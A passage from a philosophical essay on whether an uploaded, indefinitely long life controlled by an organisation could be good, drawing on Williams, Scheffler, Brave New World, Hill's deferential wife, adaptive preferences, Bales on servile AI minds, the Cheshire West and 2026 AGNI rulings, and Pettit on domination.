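Samuel Scheffler makes a separate argument that would apply even if nobody ever got bored. In *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, a lecture published in his book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he accepts that it is reasonable to fear death, but argues that we need to die if we are to keep our confidence in the value of what we do. He thinks human values belong to a creature that passes through stages of life, can lose what it has, and never has time for everything. Valuing teaching, for example, partly means giving it hours that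 could have gone to something else. If the hours never run out, a person loses nothing by giving them up, and it becomes unclear what it would mean to treat one activity as more important than another. The John Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox* compares this to John Rawls's claim that questions of justice arise only where goods are moderately scarce.

The best reply is that death is only one source of scarcity. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin give the example of a father who wants to see his child walk for the first time. Even if both live for ever, he has to be there that year. A traveller who wants to see the pyramids can't put it off indefinitely, because they are crumbling. Someone in agony gets no comfort from having plenty of time later. In *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality*, Ferrero (2015) challenges the related assumption that a life needs an ending to have a shape. He denies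 that a life as a whole needs to form a story, or that every story needs to end.

These replies show that an immortal could still have reasons to act today, but the replies are weaker in a world where someone can bring back every opportunity. If the organisation can restore any building and rerun any concert, the woman loses nothing by missing them. But it can't easily restore a particular moment in the life of another person who is changing too. So the more people in her world have lives of their own, the less Scheffler's argument should worry her.

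David Beglin's milder worry is that an immortal would have so many projects that each would matter less. Raising a child for twenty years takes up a quarter of an eighty-year life but only 2% of a thousand-year one. Still, a mother who lives to a hundred doesn't seem to love her children less than one who dies at fifty, so a project's importance can't depend simply on its share of a lifetime.

### An indefinite life and an endless one

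A life of indefinite length has no fixed end but can still end, whereas an immortal life can't. The two are easy to confuse because both contrast with dying at eighty. The New Statesman's *Is the quest for immortality worse than death?* (2019) separates them by imagining an elixir that can't be reversed, for people who also can't kill themselves. Elina never had to choose whether to take such an elixir, since she could die by refusing the next dose and an accident could have killed her at any time.

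Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin call freedom from ageing and disease "medical immortality", and invulnerability to every cause of death "true immortality". Medical immortals could still die in accidents. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin cite an estimate by the longevity researcher Steven Austad that such people would live for 5,775 years on average. If their risk of death stayed constant, about 84% would survive the first thousand years, and roughly one in 5,800 would reach 50,000.

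This distinction weakens several of the arguments above. If a person's interests would run out only after 50,000 years, almost no medical immortal would live that long. Scheffler's argument is also much weaker, because someone who may die next week still has to decide what to do first. Another argument, from Aaron Smuts, depends on literally endless time. He fears that immortals could take no pride in their achievements, because with enough time mere diligence would produce anything, just as a monkey at a typewriter would eventually produce Shakespeare. But a monkey that typed eighteen random characters every second, on a keyboard of 26 letters and a space, would take nearly two billion billion years on average to produce "to be or not to be". So if the woman wrote a good novel in her first thousand years, she could be fairly sure that it wasn't luck.

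Scheffler noticed that the boredom in Williams's argument doesn't depend on immortality, as John Danaher explains in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. At most, Elina's example shows that 342 years can be too many, which is a problem for anybody who lives that long. But the problem is when to stop living. Nothing in her story suggests that she should have refused the first dose, and Williams himself thought that death usually comes too early or too late.

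Boredom is frightening when there is no way out of it. A. G. Gorman argued in 2017 that a few people with unusual psychologies might enjoy immortality, but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them, since the only way to find out is to live far longer than anyone has. Pereira and Timmerman reply that refusing immortality is just as risky, because one might miss an infinite amount of good. But if both the possible gain and the possible loss are infinite, the expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined and so can't be used to decide.

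A finite example shows how an exit changes the choice. Refusing gives the woman 400 units, as before. Assume that she survives the scan and that each of her thousand uploaded years is worth 5 units if her interests last. If she loses interest after 300 years, the remaining 700 are worth minus 5 each, and her total is minus 2,000. Without an exit, uploading has the higher expected value only if the chance of boredom is below about 66%. If she can leave as soon as she becomes bored, her worst outcome is 1,500 units, so she should accept however likely boredom is.

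Her actual offer lacks this protection, because she can leave only if the organisation agrees. She may also be closer to true immortality than any medical immortal. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin set true immortality aside as something only religion could promise, but they mention that a person might be unable to die because another agent, such as God, would always put him back together. An organisation with backup copies of her in several places could restore her in much the same way for as long as its computers lasted.

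### Editing away boredom

A controller might be able to prevent boredom by changing the upload instead of her world. It could switch off her capacity for boredom, erase memories so that old pleasures seem new, or give her new interests when she tires of the old ones.

Switching off her boredom does little to threaten Williams's first condition, since she would keep her memories and most of her character, but it is a greater threat to the second. Suppose that she wants to live on in order to write better novels. A writer who can't be bored can't tell which chapters drag, and might keep revising the same page indefinitely. Through boredom, people notice that what they are doing is no longer worth their attention. Post45's *Bored As Hell* quotes the philosopher Martin Hägglund's view that if we couldn't be bored, we would have no reason to change how we live. Williams anticipated this change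 to her mind, writing that not being bored can be a sign of not noticing or reflecting enough, and that one could make an immortal content at every moment by stripping him of any awareness of other possibilities.

Some edits of this kind would still be welcome. A depressed patient may lose all interest in her children, and a drug that brings it back restores an aim she already had. If the woman's boredom were habitual and came from a fault in her emulation, curing it would serve Williams's second condition. But if her world had become dull, the same cure would only hide the dullness. She would need somebody other than the controller to tell her which it was, because a controller that had run out of ideas for keeping her world interesting would have an incentive to diagnose a fault in her.

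Erasing memories might work better. Christopher Belshaw observes that his boredom at seeing *Hamlet* for the twentieth time depends on remembering the other nineteen, and argues that ordinary forgetting could protect an immortal from tedium. Forgetting nineteen evenings at the theatre would hardly make the woman a different person, but forgetting whole centuries might, at least if continuity of memory is part of what matters in survival. It would also defeat any aim that depends on gradual progress, such as mastering the violin or deepening a friendship. Roy Perrett finds an endless life of forgetting nauseating, because any goal a person pursues in it is either unreachable or one she has already reached infinitely many times. An upload with a finite past is better off than that, but she might still wonder how often she had already achieved her current goal.

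Giving her new interests removes the boredom but raises the second half of Williams's dilemma. If the controller replaced all her categorical desires overnight, it would be giving her McMahan's treatment. Replacing them over three hundred years would be as gradual as the change in Chappell's rope, but each new thread would be there because the controller wanted it, as with the gardener whose employer wore her down. In every century, the life might perfectly suit the aims she had at the time and still have nothing to do with the aims that led her to agree to it.

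A hedonist sees no loss in any of this, because boredom is unpleasant and all three edits remove it. Suppose the best day of the woman's uploaded life is worth 10 units and her average day is worth 9. A controller that replayed the best day for ever, erasing her memory of it every night, would give her 3,650 units a year instead of 3,285, so according to hedonism she would be better off. She would keep the character of the woman who signed, so in one sense she would never become somebody else. But she would never remember the previous day, and she could not complete any project that took more than a day. Since erasing her memory would prevent tedium, the objection has to be Nozick's, that she wanted to do something with her time.

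These edits could also make a right to deletion useless. Elina refused the second dose because she was bored. If the elixir had removed her boredom as well as her ageing, she would probably have taken it, even if her life no longer contained anything she had once wanted to live for. The organisation could give the woman an unconditional right to deletion and then edit her so that she never felt any reason to use it.

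## Brave New World and the deferential wife: contentment that others have shaped

An organisation that can edit away a resident's boredom can also decide what she will be content with. It could even shape people from the start so that they never want anything else, as the World State does in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932). The novel describes a peaceful, comfortable society whose citizens love the roles the state has chosen for them.

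### How the World State makes people content

The state grows embryos in bottles and assigns each one to a caste, from the clever Alphas down to the Epsilons. Technicians give the lower castes less oxygen, which stunts first the brain and then the skeleton. Embryos that will become steelworkers in the tropics are exposed to hard X-rays as they pass through cool tunnels, so they come out of the bottle with a horror of cold. Future rocket engineers are kept rotating in their bottles. They are half starved when upright and get extra food when upside down, so as adults they are truly happy only when standing on their heads.

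Training continues in the nursery. Nurses let eight-month-old Deltas crawl towards picture books and roses, then set off sirens and electrify the floor. After two hundred such lessons, the children will hate books and flowers for life. The state makes them hate flowers because people who love nature can enjoy it without buying anything. Older children hear lessons in their sleep. A voice tells young Betas how glad they are to be Betas, repeating the lesson 120 times a session, three times a week for thirty months, or about 47,000 times in all. The Director of the centre says that the secret of happiness and virtue is "liking what you've got to do".

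The conditioning in *Brave New World* mostly succeeds in making people content. A typical worker does seven and a half hours of easy labour, then has games, sex, films that he can feel as well as see, and a ration of the drug soma. Lars in *Friendship Is Optimal* at least gave a sort of consent before the AI changed him, but a Delta had no earlier wants that anyone could have taken into account.

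### The right to be unhappy

Mustapha Mond, one of the World Controllers, defends this system to John. Londoners call John the Savage because he grew up on a reservation, where he read Shakespeare. Some Deltas have just attacked him because he tried to set them free by throwing their soma out of a window.

Mond admits that people lose something under the system. He keeps banned books in his safe, agrees that *Othello* is better than the films, and gave up his own work in physics to become a Controller. But he thinks that tragedy, open-ended science and religion threaten stability, and that people can't be happy without it. John asks why the state doesn't make everyone an Alpha. Mond replies that the Controllers tried this by settling 22,000 Alphas on Cyprus and leaving them to govern themselves. Nobody wanted the dull jobs, and within six years there was a civil war. After 19,000 had died,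 the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. The state also tried a four-hour working day in Ireland, and the Irish became restless and took more soma.

These experiments support less than Mond thinks, because he draws conclusions about human beings in general from people the state had conditioned. The Alphas on Cyprus had all been conditioned for important work, so their failure shows only that people raised to expect the top jobs are bad at sharing out the others. The Irish workers' conditioning had left them with little to do in their free time.

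John objects instead that life in London involves too little sacrifice, and that people there get rid of everything unpleasant rather than learning to put up with it. Mond answers that the state provides for this by making everyone take a Violent Passion Surrogate once a month. It floods the body with adrenalin and, he says, has all the tonic effects of murdering Desdemona with none of the inconveniences. John says that he likes the inconveniences. He wants God, poetry, real danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond tells him that he is "claiming the right to be unhappy", and John agrees. Mond then lists what comes with that right, including the right to grow old and ugly, have cancer, go hungry, catch typhoid and live in constant fear of tomorrow. After a long silence, John claims them all.

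John could have claimed fewer of the miseries on Mond's list. A free country can vaccinate its citizens against typhoid without banning poetry, and most of the diseases on the list have nothing to do with freedom. Fear of tomorrow is different, because anyone who makes real choices can choose badly and knows it. John can also claim a right to unhappiness without wanting to be unhappy, just as a woman can insist on choosing her own husband without hoping for a bad marriage. He needs the freedom to take risks that the state would rather he didn't take.

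Mond tells John he's welcome to it, but this isn't quite true. The state sends Alphas who become too independent to islands, where they live among other interesting people, and Mond regards this as a reward. When John asks to join them, Mond refuses because he wants to continue the experiment. John goes to live alone in a lighthouse, but crowds come to stare at him, and he hangs himself, having found no other way to escape.

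John's claim is also hard to extend to the Deltas. John finds London worse than the life he had before, but a Delta has no other life to compare it with and would turn down the right to be unhappy if somebody offered it. Anyone who thinks something has gone wrong in the Delta's life has to explain what it is without appealing to any complaint from him.

### What the deferential wife gets wrong

Huxley's example contains so many horrors that it is hard to tell which of them makes it objectionable. In *Servility and self-respect* (1991, first published in 1973), the American philosopher Thomas Hill describes a much more ordinary case. A woman is devoted to serving her husband. She buys the clothes he prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his career, counting her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. She rarely forms interests or ideals of her own, and when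 she does, she thinks they matter less than his. Nobody threatens her, and she is happy and proud to serve him.

Hill felt that something was morally wrong with the wife's deference but saw that this was hard to defend. If she sacrifices only her own interests, nobody else seems to have any right to complain. His answer is that she is mistaken about her own moral standing, because she has the same basic rights as her husband and fails to appreciate them. In *Self-respect reconsidered* (2012), he says a person can fail in this way either by not knowing that she is an equal or by valuing that status less than she should.

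A wife could behave the same way as Hill's deferential wife without being servile. She might buy the same clothes and move to the same city because she loves her husband and enjoys pleasing him, while knowing that she could say no and that her wishes count as much as his. The deferential wife doesn't think she has a right to an equal say, so she can't really be said to waive it.

Hill draws on Kant to explain whom she wrongs. He argues, roughly, that morality gives everyone equal rights, so a person who respects morality has to take her own rights seriously along with everyone else's. Stark (1997), in *The Rationality of Valuing Oneself*, summarises this as the view that she violates a duty to herself. Whether anyone should blame her is a separate question. *The Deferential Wife Revisited* (2010) rejects two arguments for excusing people in deprived circumstances, but holds that their circumstances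 can sometimes justify what they do, if one can fairly read their actions as a protest against an attempt to degrade them.

It is harder to show that the deferential wife lacks autonomy. Michael Garnett's *Ghost-Written Lives* presents this as a dilemma. If autonomy means being governed by one's own deepest values, she may have it, because deference may be her deepest value. She may have thought about it carefully, and she may have learned it just as other people learn theirs. If we say instead that she lacks autonomy because her values are mistaken, we need to explain what being right has to do with governing oneself.

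Garnett's solution is to look at the wife's relationship with her husband instead of her psychology. The deferential wife treats her husband's wishes as weighty reasons to act, almost whatever they are. That puts him in charge of her life, even if she chose the arrangement. Garnett distinguishes this from love. A loving wife might refuse to buy her husband cigarettes because she cares about his wellbeing, while a deferential one would fetch them because he asked. On this account, a wife can choose deference autonomously, but she will have less autonomy in her life as a result.

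The woman of forty might let the organisation run her world because she thinks it would do the job well, and still regard her own opinion as worth as much as anybody's. She would then be under its power without being servile. Or, after three centuries of having every decision made well for her, she might be just as happy but have come to feel that it isn't her place to have opinions about such things.

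### The fox and the grapes

Hill's criticism is moral, so a hedonist can accept it and still think that the wife's life goes very well for her. A different argument directly challenges that view.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster asks how a utilitarian who measures welfare by satisfied wants can assess the fox's situation. The fox doesn't want the grapes, so keeping them out of his reach seems to do him no harm. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't reach them, so it is circular to use his lack of interest to justify keeping them from him.

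Elster doesn't think every adjustment to circumstances is suspect. A Stoic decides to train himself to want less, whereas the fox changes his mind without noticing, because it is unpleasant to want what he can't have. Someone who prefers the country after living in both the city and the country has learned something about them, but the fox has learned nothing about the grapes. A useful test is to remove the obstacle. If a branch drops within reach and the fox starts eating, he was indifferent earlier because he couldn't reach the grapes, not because he disliked them.

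The test gives an odd result for Huxley's Deltas, who scream when the nurses offer them the roses again. Their dislike is thoroughly stable because somebody deliberately made it so. Elster distinguishes this sort of manipulation from sour grapes, which need no manipulator. Both count as adaptive preferences in the wide sense, but they call for different evidence. Opening the door would reveal a lot about a resident who had merely got used to having no way out, but very little if the organisation had removed the resident's wish to leave.

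Amartya Sen, the Indian economist and philosopher, turned this into a general objection to measuring how well people are doing by how satisfied they feel. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), he argues that beggars, landless labourers and dominated housewives may learn to take pleasure in small mercies because they couldn't carry on otherwise, and that it would be a serious mistake to conclude that they have lost little. Sen also cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Allocating medical care by these answers would have favoured the men, although widows in Bengal were among the people with the least food and medical care.

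In Sen's alternative, the capability approach, we judge how well people are doing by what they are actually able to do and be. A famine victim and a fasting monk may eat equally little, but the monk could have eaten. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play, friendship, planning one's own life and control over one's environment. She argues that governments should bring everyone up to a threshold in each, and that plenty of one doesn't make up for too little of another. She describes a group of women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and too little food. They weren't angry about it, and didn't think of themselves as malnourished, until they learned from a government programme how other people lived.

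The uploaded life would score very well on most of Nussbaum's list and very badly on control over one's environment. If more of one capability can't make up for too little of another, extra happy centuries don't compensate for that lack of control. But the list covers what a society owes people, who may choose how much use to make of it. It can therefore support the claim that the organisation ought to offer better terms without implying that the woman should turn down the terms she has. She might reasonably answer that lacking one capability is better than dying and losing all ten.

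### Happiness that is informed and one's own

L. W. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), tries to answer the objection without a list. He thinks that a person's life goes well when she is happy with it, provided that her happiness is informed and autonomous, which he calls authentic. Her happiness is informed if she would still be satisfied if she knew the facts, and autonomous if the standards by which she judges her life don't come from indoctrination, brainwashing or training for a role.

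Sumner leaves much of the judgment about a person's happiness to the person herself. If a widow discovers that her husband was unfaithful for years, she may decide that her happiness was a sham or that those were good years all the same, and nobody else is entitled to correct her. He also thinks we should believe people who say they are happy unless we have some reason to suspect that one of the conditions isn't met. This seems about right for everyday life. The deferential wife is a hard case because her standards may well come from training for a role, but many other people's standards do too.

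Suppose two of the uploads are allowed to have a daughter, who grows up in the organisation's world. Her parents tell her about Earth and the agreement they signed. She argues with them, reads whatever she likes, and nobody alters her mind. Her contentment seems about as authentic as that of a child who grows up on a small island. She is still in the organisation's power, but she passes Sumner's test because it depends on where her standards came from, not on who could switch her off.

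A Delta clearly fails, but only on the condition about autonomy. He would still scream at roses if we told him everything there is to know about them, so his satisfaction with a life without them may be perfectly well informed. It is also hard to say what he would have been happy with if his standards had been his own, because he had none before the nurses conditioned him. With more oxygen as an embryo and a different upbringing, he would have been a very different person.

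It also isn't clear what failing the test means for the Delta's welfare. Inauthentic happiness must count for something, because otherwise a cheerful Delta would be no better off than a listless one, and there would be no point in trying to cheer him up. Even if it counts for less than authentic happiness, a long life can make up for the difference. With the earlier scores of 9 and 6, counting the woman's uploaded happiness at half its value only delays the year in which it overtakes her mortal life from the twenty-seventh to the fifty-fourth.

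In *Against Willing Servitude* (2024), Adam Bales retells a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth is less industrious but is doing well in her own way, until the dean hypnotises her, without her agreement, into a psychological twin of Ann. The two now have the same values and are equally pleased with their work, yet most people would say that Ann governs her own life and that Beth's autonomy has suffered badly. If so, we can't tell whether someone's contentment is authentic by examining only how she is now.

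Consent could solve this, depending on what she consents to. Suppose the woman of forty is still painfully homesick after ten years as an upload, and asks the organisation to dull the feeling. She knows what the edit will do and has her own reasons for wanting it. She is like Elster's Stoic, or someone who takes an antidepressant, and her later contentment seems to be her own. Now suppose she signed a general permission at the start for any edits that would keep her content, and the organisation uses it to make her stop caring about the outside world. If we tell her afterwards exactly what happened, she won't mind. She meets the first condition again, but the organisation chose her new standards, and she agreed only to let it choose.

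The organisation could therefore satisfy Sumner by making only the specific edits she requests. But it would be hard for her to check that it had made no others, because a wish to be less homesick would feel the same to her whether it grew out of her own thinking or the organisation had planted it the week before.

### In defence of shaped contentment

Some of the disgust readers feel for the World State has other causes. The British philosopher David Pearce, who argues that biotechnology should abolish suffering, makes this point in *Brave New World?* (2000), an essay collected in his *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (2017). He observes that Huxley's characters aren't very happy. Bernard Marx is always discontented, Helmholtz Watson is frustrated by the rubbish he has to write, and the Director ends up humiliated. Soma dulls people or gives them a holiday, but a better technology might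 make them livelier and more curious. In the section *False Happiness*, Pearce argues that we aren't entitled to judge every drug-based civilisation by a single fictional model. In *Things Go Wrong*, he says that the idea that engineered bliss is inherently wrong rests on "obscure metaphysics as well as questionable ethics".

Much of this is right. Electric shocks for babies would be wrong whatever their purpose, and starving embryos of oxygen makes people less able to enjoy anything, so a general case against engineered happiness shouldn't rely on either. Charles McCormick, in *Universal Utopia. An Oxymoron?*, replies that we should look at how people actually use such technologies, and that genetic engineering goes to those who can afford it. That is a fair worry about who would benefit, but it doesn't show that the happiness would be worth less to those who got it. Who controls a person's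 mood is more relevant. Someone who raises her own mood, and can lower it again, has gained an option. Pearce's improvements would remove most of what is ugly in Huxley's world, but a Controller could administer them just as easily, and he would still rule his subjects, however happy and lively they became.

Another defence is that parents, schools and advertisers shape everyone's wants before we can object. Mond says that people believe things only because someone has conditioned them to. If such influence disqualified a person's contentment, nobody's would count, and the deferential wife would be no worse off than her feminist neighbour.

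But some ways of shaping people leave them more able to change their minds than others. A mother who brings up her daughter to love the violin usually also gives her the means to decide, at sixteen, that she would rather play football. The nurses aim to make this kind of change impossible. It also matters whose purposes the shaping serves. The Deltas are made to hate flowers because this benefits the transport and sports industries, without regard for whether it is good for the Deltas. A third difference is whether people still approve of the influence once they know about it. Plenty of people know exactly how their parents made them love music and are grateful for it, but a Beta who heard the recording played back might feel less glad to be a Beta. These differences are matters of degree, so many cases are unclear, and the deferential wife is probably one of them.

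In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader argues that outsiders who diagnose adaptive preferences are too quick to assume that poor women who accept bad conditions have no real wills of their own. A woman who eats last and least may know that she is hungry but have worked out that keeping the peace with her in-laws is the best way to protect her children. Garnett makes a related point, that most women who enter unequal relationships probably do so because it is their best option among bad ones. In that case the fault lies with the options, and telling these women that their desires are defective insults people who are already badly off.

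Khader still thinks preferences deserve suspicion if they are bad for a person's basic flourishing and the person would probably give them up under better conditions. But she wants outsiders to find this out by talking to the person and improving her options, not by overruling her. This sensible advice would also apply to a resident who said that she was happy with the organisation. Somebody should talk to her about what other lives are like and offer her one. An aid worker can do that in a village, but a visitor to the organisation's world would need the organisation's permission, and there may be no other life left to offer.

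### Minds made to enjoy serving

The defence of shaped contentment is strongest when the mind has never been any different. Bales considers AI systems that matter morally, are about as sophisticated as humans, and come into existence wanting only to serve us. They love their work, nobody forces them to do it, and it never requires anything immoral. He argues that creating such a system would still impair its autonomy.

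One of his reasons is that its desires would all be derivative. It would want to vacuum because a human wants a clean floor, and to cook because a human wants dinner. Bales finds it more servile than Hill's deferential wife, since even she must have a few wishes of her own. His other reason is about how it got these desires. We all start with some desires we can't get rid of, such as for food and warmth, but we have many others, and nobody gave us the whole set to make us useful. Bales thinks designing a mind this way shows a lack of respect for it as an agent. He accepts that a creator could choose a being's goals without wronging it, if the creator had its flourishing in mind and left it plenty of freedom to work out how to flourish.

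The opposing argument, based on welfare, is that the servant enjoys its life and gets everything it wants. If its makers hadn't given it the desire to serve, they would have built a different system or none at all, so this servant would not have existed in a freer form. It is therefore hard to see how they have made it worse off.

Bales replies that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. A husband shouldn't change his wife's order to a salad while she is away from the table, even if she would enjoy it just as much. A couple shouldn't conceive a child in order to sell it into slavery, even if the child's life would be worth living. These examples convincingly show that the makers did something wrong, but not that the servant's life is a bad one. To show that, Bales needs his view that autonomy is a central part of a good life, which a hedonist will not accept.

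The organisation couldn't use the welfare argument to excuse reshaping the woman of forty, because she already exists and has forty years of another life to lose. But it could use the argument to excuse creating her neighbours. It could easily fill her street with minds that had never wanted anything except to be her friends, and they would be delighted with their lives. If Bales is right, the organisation would wrong every one of them, and part of her happiness would depend on that wrong.

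## Care homes and the Cheshire West ruling: comfort without liberty

Many people with dementia or severe learning disabilities already live in comfortable homes that other people run and that they aren't free to leave. A good number enjoy this life, though nobody designed them to. In 2014 British judges had to decide whether three such people had lost their liberty.

The UK Supreme Court's *P v Cheshire West and Chester Council* (2014) concerned two sisters, whom the court called MIG and MEG, and a man it called P. MIG lived with a foster mother to whom she was devoted, and went out to college every day. She never tried to leave, but someone would have stopped her if she had. MEG lived in a residential home for adolescents with complex needs, where staff sometimes restrained her and gave her tranquillisers. P, who has Down's syndrome and cerebral palsy, had lived with his mother until he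 was 37, when her health began to fail. He then moved to a shared, staffed bungalow near her home, and a helper often took him out. The lower courts had found that all three arrangements were in the person's best interests.

The justices had to decide whether these arrangements deprived P and the sisters of their liberty, which Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. All seven thought so in P's case, and four of the seven thought so in the sisters' case. The majority asked only whether a person was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave. It didn't matter whether the person wanted to leave, how normal the home was or how kind the carers' intentions were.

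Lady Hale, who gave the main judgment, argued that liberty must mean the same for everyone. If she had to live in a particular place, under constant monitoring, and couldn't move away without permission, she would have lost her liberty, so a disabled person in that position had lost it too. It should make no difference that the arrangements were comfortable, or even that they made the person's life as enjoyable as possible. "A gilded cage is still a cage," she said, in a passage that Local Government Lawyer's *Landmark Supreme Court ruling sets out test on deprivations of liberty* quotes.

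Her remark separates how good a life is from whether the person living it is free. MIG's foster home may have been the best place for her, and the ruling left her there. It required only that a court or an official procedure authorise the arrangement. An independent professional had to check that she couldn't make the decision herself and that living there was good for her, with further checks from time to time. Parliament had created the procedure after a case in which a hospital kept an autistic man under its complete control and he had no effective way to challenge it.

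The three dissenters thought the degree of intrusion mattered, and that MIG's and MEG's care was no more confining than their safety required. They said nobody using ordinary language would describe people living happily in a domestic setting as deprived of their liberty. They have a point about ordinary language, though people rarely have to describe someone who is happy at home but whom others would stop from leaving.

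The ruling led to a sharp rise in applications for authorisation in England, from 13,715 in 2013–14 to 137,540 the following year, according to Solicitors Journal's *AGNI and the end of the acid test* (2026). By 2022–23 councils were receiving around 300,000 a year and had a backlog of more than 120,000, although the law gave them 21 days to process each one. Assessors spent much of their time on people who were living contentedly, while others who were trying to get out waited in the same queue.

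### The 2026 ruling

On 2 June 2026, in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (AGNI), seven UK Supreme Court justices unanimously overruled the 2014 decision. The case began with a Northern Irish minister's plan to change an official code of practice so that people of sixteen and over who lacked the legal capacity to decide about their care could still consent to confinement by expressing their wishes and feelings. The Attorney General asked whether this was compatible with Article 5. Local Government Lawyer's *The Supreme Court's ruling in AGNI* reports that, after a three-day hearing in October 2025, the justices said it was, and also rejected the 2014 test as "too crude in its application". One of the seven was Lord Hodge, who had dissented in 2014.

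Article 5 now applies if a person is confined to a restricted place for a significant time, she has not validly consented, and the state is responsible. Assessors look at her whole situation to decide whether she is confined, and no single factor is decisive. The government's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), lists the relevant factors: the type, duration and effects of the restrictions, how staff carry them out, whether she objects, how normal the arrangements are, what they are for, and how much they differ from confinement in a prison cell.

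Consent now requires much less than legal capacity. A person can consent if she is aware enough of how she lives to know, and to communicate, whether she is happy with it. If there is serious doubt about this, assessors mustn't infer that she consents. These rules took effect at once across the UK, and 39 Essex Chambers point out that nobody can appeal against them to the European Court of Human Rights, because the judgment didn't decide any particular person's rights.

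The justices also reconsidered the sisters' cases and decided that neither had been deprived of her liberty. Deans Court Chambers' *Court of Protection* explains that MIG's happiness with her home was enough to count as valid consent. So was MEG's, despite the tranquillisers and some outbursts when she was upset. The justices left P's case open but doubted that he had been deprived of his liberty.

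Contentment can now amount to consent, and it can also help to show that a person isn't confined in the first place. The second role has proved more powerful. Mills & Reeve's *An Important Post-AGNI Decision* (2026) describes BM, an autistic boy of sixteen with a severe learning disability. He lives behind locked doors and windows, with at least three staff looking after him and someone awake to watch him at night. The judge found that BM was content but didn't understand the arrangements well enough to consent to them. The judge still held that he wasn't confined, on the grounds that he regarded the place as home and the restrictions were really a form of support. So a person can live behind locked doors without having consented, even in the new and undemanding sense, and still have his liberty under Article 5.

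That is less absurd than it sounds, because BM would need close supervision wherever he lived, so his disability limits him at least as much as his carers do. The guidance similarly says that a person constrained by her own illness is unlikely to count as deprived of her liberty. The woman of forty, by contrast, could run her own life as an upload if the organisation had not reserved the right to run it for her.

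The lower courts don't yet agree on what counts as a deprivation of liberty. In July a judge found that supported living "clearly" deprived a woman in Oxfordshire of her liberty, though her restrictions look lighter than BM's. Weightmans' *Picking Up The Pieces* (2026) reports that the main issue was whether she consented, and that she had told different people different things. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026) discusses a Northern Irish decision in which the judge observed that without a bright line "different judges can and will reach different decisions in very similar cases".

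Three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. But people who fall outside Article 5 still have other legal protections, and Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI resources*, by a barrister who acted for the Attorney General, notes how much the justices relied on these. How well the protections work will depend on how often someone checks that they are in place. In a case about 18-year-old twin sisters, described in Mills & Reeve's *Post-AGNI Decision* (2026), the judge checked that both had been referred for an independent advocate before closing the proceedings.

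The new law works best when a resident objects. In October a judge considered the case of BW, a woman who was objecting as loudly and as often as her condition allowed. *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection, 2026) reports that the judge considered her the "very exemplar" of why the state must provide safeguards. The difficulty is with residents who say nothing. Davidson (2026), in *A gilded cage is no longer a cage*, raises the problem of distinguishing genuine consent from passive acquiescence, and the government's guidance warns assessors to look for sedation, fear and the wish not to be a burden. But a resident may also have come to like the home because she had no alternative, and such an adaptive preference could pass all these checks. Liking the home would not have prevented an independent review under the 2014 test, but now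 it might.

The woman of forty differs from all these people because she can make her own decisions, and the law has always let a capable adult consent to confinement. But her signature might not bind her permanently. In *Storck v Germany* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights considered a young woman whose father had put her in a private clinic when she was eighteen. She tried repeatedly to escape, and once the police brought her back. The court held that people don't lose the protection of Article 5 merely because they gave themselves up to be detained, and that her attempts to leave showed she didn't agree to stay. If an upload had the same protection, her consent would count only while she still agreed, so a prudent controller would want to make sure she kept agreeing.

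### The kind master

The 2014 ruling treated MIG as unfree although nobody had ever needed to stop her leaving. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives one reason to think this in *Republicanism* (1997), where he argues that a person is unfree when somebody else can interfere in her choices arbitrarily, meaning without having to take account of her interests and opinions. A kindly master still dominates his slave in this sense, because the slave can do as he likes only with the master's permission.

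In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit's favourite example is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband, Torvald, adores her and forbids her almost nothing except macaroons. But nineteenth-century law allowed him to deny her much more, so she has to keep him in a good mood. Pettit thinks free people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, and Nora can't safely do that with Torvald.

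Pettit also argues for this view, starting from a point of Isaiah Berlin's. Suppose somebody has locked one of two doors in front of you. You can't make yourself free to go through it by ceasing to want to, or else prisoners could free themselves by learning to love their cells. In *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), Pettit adds a doorkeeper who will open either door, but only while he likes you. Pettit argues that if you could make yourself free by flattering the doorkeeper, prisoners could free themselves by charming their guards. Anyone who rejects the first kind of liberation should reject the second.

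The comparison is imperfect because a prisoner may charm his way out of a cell, but he can't get out by learning to love it. His release would still be precarious, because he would have to go on being charming to keep it.

Pettit doesn't think that all power over a person is domination. A judge can send someone to prison, but she has to follow the law, give reasons and accept that another court may reverse her decision. The safeguards that MIG gained in 2014 worked roughly this way. Her carers could still stop her at the door, but someone independent could ask them why. On Pettit's account, these checks therefore added to her freedom, even if her daily life stayed the same.

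Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, in separate essays of 2008, reply that a person is unfree only to the extent that others would actually interfere if she tried various things. Most slaves with kind masters are still unfree on this view, because their masters would become much less kind if the slaves stopped bowing. Nora can have nearly anything she likes, but not if she also insults Torvald. If a master really wouldn't interfere whatever the slave did, Carter and Kramer see no loss of freedom. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who is strong and clever enough to rule his neighbours, but hates the idea and goes off to live by himself. It would be strange to say that his neighbours are less free because he is nearby.

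Thomas Simpson goes further in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). Any institution strong enough to restrain the powerful depends on many people cooperating, and those people could dominate anyone if they acted together. If that ability alone made us unfree, nobody could be free. An account of freedom therefore seems to need to consider how likely people are to use their power.

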